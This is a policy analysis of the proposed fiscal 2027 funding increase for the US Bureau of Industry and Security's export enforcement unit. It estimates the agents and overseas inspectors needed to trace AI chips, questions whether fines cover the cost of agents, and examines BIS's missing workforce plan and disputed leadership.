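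The House Appropriations Committee has again backed the full request. Its fiscal 2027 bill would give BIS $450 million while cutting the Commerce Department as a whole by $981 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13 (House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026)), but the full House had not voted on it by the end of June (American Action Forum's *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report*). Senate work on spending bills had stalled by July, and the House Appropriations Committee blamed Senate Democrats.

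Congress then passed a stopgap law that keeps most programs at their fiscal 2026 funding level until December 11 (GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported on November 30 that another stopgap was the most likely next step. The White House had sent Congress a list of extra funding to attach to it, including money for missile defense and wildfires, but none of the items Trapnell names is for BIS.

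The administration has suggested that the next stopgap run to March 31. BIS would then operate on its 2026 budget for the first half of fiscal 2027. Even if Congress granted the whole request in April, the enforcement unit would have six months left in the fiscal year to start filling 370 positions. It added only 76 positions between 2013 and 2024.

### Would 250 more agents at home be enough?

BIS justified the fiscal 2026 request by promising to cut the average caseload from 23 cases per agent to between 6 and 10. The 193 new agents would have brought the number of investigators to about 343. The estimated 3,450 open cases would then have averaged about 10 per agent, the top of the promised range. With the 250 domestic agents in the new request instead, the average would be about 9.

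Those averages assume that the number of cases stays the same, but it would probably rise, because the new agents would be hired to pursue leads that are waiting. If each agent's 19 leads became cases, on top of the 26 cases per agent that BIS counts elsewhere in the request, the total would be 6,750, and 400 investigators would still have about 17 each. BIS would need about 675 investigators to reduce that to 10. Many leads come to nothing, so BIS probably needs between 400 and 675.

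AI chip cases would also have to compete with other cases for the new agents' time, because the published breakdown doesn't reserve any of the 290 positions for chip cases.

### Visiting every large data center twice a year

The request for 65 overseas officials is easier to test, because inspections of data centers are a fairly predictable kind of work. Take "large" to mean a site with more than about 760 H100s, the threshold in the November 2026 rule on data centers with Chinese customers. An estimate of the inspectors needed rests on these assumptions:

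- There are 500 such sites outside the United States and China, so two visits a year to each make 1,000 visits.
- Inspectors work in pairs, as BIS's traveling teams do.
- Each inspector spends four days on a visit: one to prepare the list of serial numbers, one to travel, one at the site, and one to write up the results.
- Each inspector has 220 working days a year after leave and training.

1,000 visits × 2 inspectors × 4 days ÷ 220 days ≈ 37 inspectors

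BIS would also need staff for the checks it already does. Eleven officers made most of the fiscal 2025 checks, which covered many kinds of goods. Adding these officers brings the total to 48, well below 65.

The number of sites is the weakest assumption, because BIS has not published a count. Epoch AI's figures imply that roughly 4 million H100-equivalents were outside the United States and China at the end of 2025. Spread over 500 sites, they would average 8,000 per site, which is plausible. But the same hardware could fill more than 5,000 sites of the minimum size, and the amount of hardware has grown since.

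| Large sites | Officers needed, 22 servers checked per visit | Officers needed, 230 servers checked per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 26 | 41 |
| 500 | 48 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 84 | 157 |
| 2,000 | 157 | 302 |

The shorter visit is usually enough to detect a 10 percent gap. The longer visit can detect a 1 percent gap but takes about four more days at each site. All figures in the table include the 11 officers for existing work.

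With 65 officers, BIS could make the shorter visits to about 740 sites twice a year. With 25, it could cover about 190. If there are only a few hundred large sites, the request would therefore let BIS inspect most of them instead of only the largest.

In practice 65 officials would probably cover fewer, because some may be analysts and officers also spend time with foreign police, customs services and companies. If a host government limits visits, inspectors could be idle there while sites in another country go unvisited. Inspectors would travel less and could visit more sites where data centers are close together, as they are around Johor.

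The visits would also create work for agents in the United States. If 6 percent of the visits found signs of a violation, as BIS's checks on Russian diversion did, agents would get about 60 new cases a year. Cases take four to five years, so 240 to 300 would eventually be open at once. At 10 cases per agent, that would occupy 24 to 30 agents.

The inspectors and agents would together cost $36 million to $39 million a year, about a fifth of the increase that the enforcement unit wants. Congress could therefore pay for the inspections even if it cut the request as sharply as it did for 2026. BIS's fiscal 2026 budget put overseas enforcement at $19.5 million for what would have been 30 officers, or about $650,000 each. At that rate, 37 inspectors would cost $24 million a year. The 24 to 30 agents would add $12 million to $15 million. Private auditors might make the same visits for much less,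 if BIS could trust them.

### Do agents pay for themselves?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators that export enforcement agents make "way, way more revenue for the United States" than they cost. Mondaq quotes a more precise version, that agents bring in "between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually". At that rate, the new agents and their support staff would bring in an additional $456 million to $1.5 billion a year in fines.

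The average penalties per BIS special agent seem to support Lutnick, but a few very large cases pull that average well above the level of most years. In its fiscal 2026 request, BIS said each agent had generated more than $3.3 million in penalties a year since 2012. A new position costs about $485,000, so the return would be nearly sevenfold. The average includes $1.19 billion in penalties against the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE and $300 million against Seagate.

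| Period | Penalties | Largest known settlement | Enforcement unit's yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | About $11.5 million | – | $86 million |
| Calendar 2025 | About $324 million | Cadence, $95 million | $87 million |
| First six and a half months of fiscal 2026 | $258 million, civil only | Applied Materials, $252.5 million | $122 million |

In fiscal 2024, 150 agents brought in about $77,000 each, a small fraction of what they cost. At $3.3 million each, they would have brought in almost $500 million.

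A single $252.5 million settlement with Applied Materials accounts for 98 percent of the $258 million for fiscal 2026. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) dates the settlement to February 11. All the other civil cases in those six and a half months came to about $5.5 million.

Based on figures in the *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*, penalties rose about twentyfold from 2024 to 2025 while the enforcement unit's budget hardly changed, which also weakens the argument that more agents mean more fines. Some of the cases were already under way, and the new leadership may have pushed for larger penalties. The size of a settlement also depends on what the company sold. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum for its 56 illegal shipments, which Fenwick reports went to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, so more agents could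 not have increased that penalty.

The new agents could still pay for themselves. One additional settlement the size of Applied Materials' every 20 months would cover their annual cost of $151.9 million. It is unknown whether enough large companies have violations on that scale, and fewer should if the penalties deter them.

Fines are a poor reason to hire people to trace AI chips. Agents would bring in the most money by investigating manufacturers with large American assets. An agent who spent three years following servers through shell companies in Malaysia might stop thousands of chips from reaching China without collecting any fines. If Congress judged agents by revenue, BIS would have a reason to avoid those cases.

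### The missing workforce plan

BIS has not published its reasoning for the figure of 669 positions. In its 2025 audit, GAO faulted the bureau for having no long-term workforce plan, which would estimate how many people it will need over the next few years and with what skills.

To make such an estimate, an agency has to know what its staff do, how often, and how long it takes. BIS counts its end-use checks but gave GAO no figure for how long one takes. Without that number, nobody can work out how many officers another 1,000 checks would require. The estimate above uses an assumed four days for each inspector, which BIS could replace with an average from its own travel records.

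In 2016, BIS assessed its workload and recommended how it should grow from fiscal 2018 through 2022. GAO found no mention of the plan in the budget requests for those years. BIS could not explain what had happened to the plan because the employees who had worked on it were gone.

BIS told GAO that it plans year by year because its funding is too volatile to forecast further ahead. That is understandable, given that it asked for 226 people in its fiscal 2026 request and got 52. But unpredictable funding is also a reason to have a plan, because BIS has to decide which jobs to fill first when it gets fewer people than it asked for.

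In March 2024 BIS produced what it called a workload assessment and said its numbers were based on a staffing model. GAO asked for the analysis, but BIS did not provide the model. The Commerce Department, by contrast, had hired a contractor to estimate workload and staffing for its supply-chain office.

BIS still seems to have no fixed target. Since then, it has requested 18 more officers abroad in one year and 40 more in the next. Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Even a tenfold increase would mean about 3,000 positions, more than four times what he was requesting.

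Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation in June 2025, but in December 2025 it said it did not plan to respond further. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

### Money, technology, staff or leadership?

Kessler attributes weak enforcement to a shortage of staff at BIS. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports the budget request, agrees but also wants BIS to modernize its technology. The request seems to include little money for that. The remaining $27 million for the 57 analysts comes to about $475,000 each, close to the cost of an agent, so staff probably account for nearly all of the enforcement unit's increase. BIS has estimated that modernization would cost $25 million a year for four years. If BIS hires new agents before it improves its tools, they will have to work with the slow searches and incomplete records that the inspector general found.

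New funding would also take time to produce experienced staff. BIS lost about a fifth of its employees between 2024 and April 2026, mostly outside enforcement. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* lists turnover among the causes of slower licensing and less contact with the public. In its fiscal 2026 request, BIS expected 226 new enforcement positions to provide only 176 full-time years of work at first. At that rate, 370 positions would provide about 288, and new agents are unlikely to be ready for a case spanning four countries.

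Elizabeth Warren puts most of the blame on BIS's leaders. In her July letter for the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she accuses them of stalling licenses, halting additions to the Entity List and suspending rules such as the one on affiliates. She also asks whether they have stopped employees from holding routine discussions with trading partners. Warren is a Democrat criticizing a Republican administration, but a lack of money doesn't easily explain some of her evidence. For example, adding a company to the Entity List costs little once analysts have prepared the case.

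Penalties jumped in 2025 without a larger enforcement budget, which supports BIS leaders' claim to be tougher on violators. The jump also suggests that leaders' decisions can matter as much as staffing.

These explanations can all be partly true, and BIS has records that would help to separate them:

| Explanation | What BIS's records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Too little money | Strong leads that nobody opened because agents had no time; faster progress in offices that gained agents |
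| Poor technology | Specialists spending most of their time on searches; more violations found per check after they get new tools |
| Slow hiring and departures | Many funded positions still empty; cases that stopped when an agent or engineer left |
| Decisions by leaders | Finished recommendations for listings, penalties or charges that waited months for approval |

BIS could use the fiscal 2026 increase to test the first explanation, since Mondaq reports that agents hired that year are already working on cases. It could compare field offices that gained agents with those that did not, by how many leads each opened and how long it took to act on them. If the offices that gained agents did no better, hiring another 290 would be a doubtful investment.

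The most useful evidence in the dispute over leadership would be the dates when staff recommended action in each case and when their superiors decided. The reported list of more than 100 companies that BIS held off adding to the Entity List would be a good place to start, as would the chip-smuggling evidence that former officials say the department ignored. Congress could confidentially request those dates and monthly counts of filled positions before deciding on the full $450 million.
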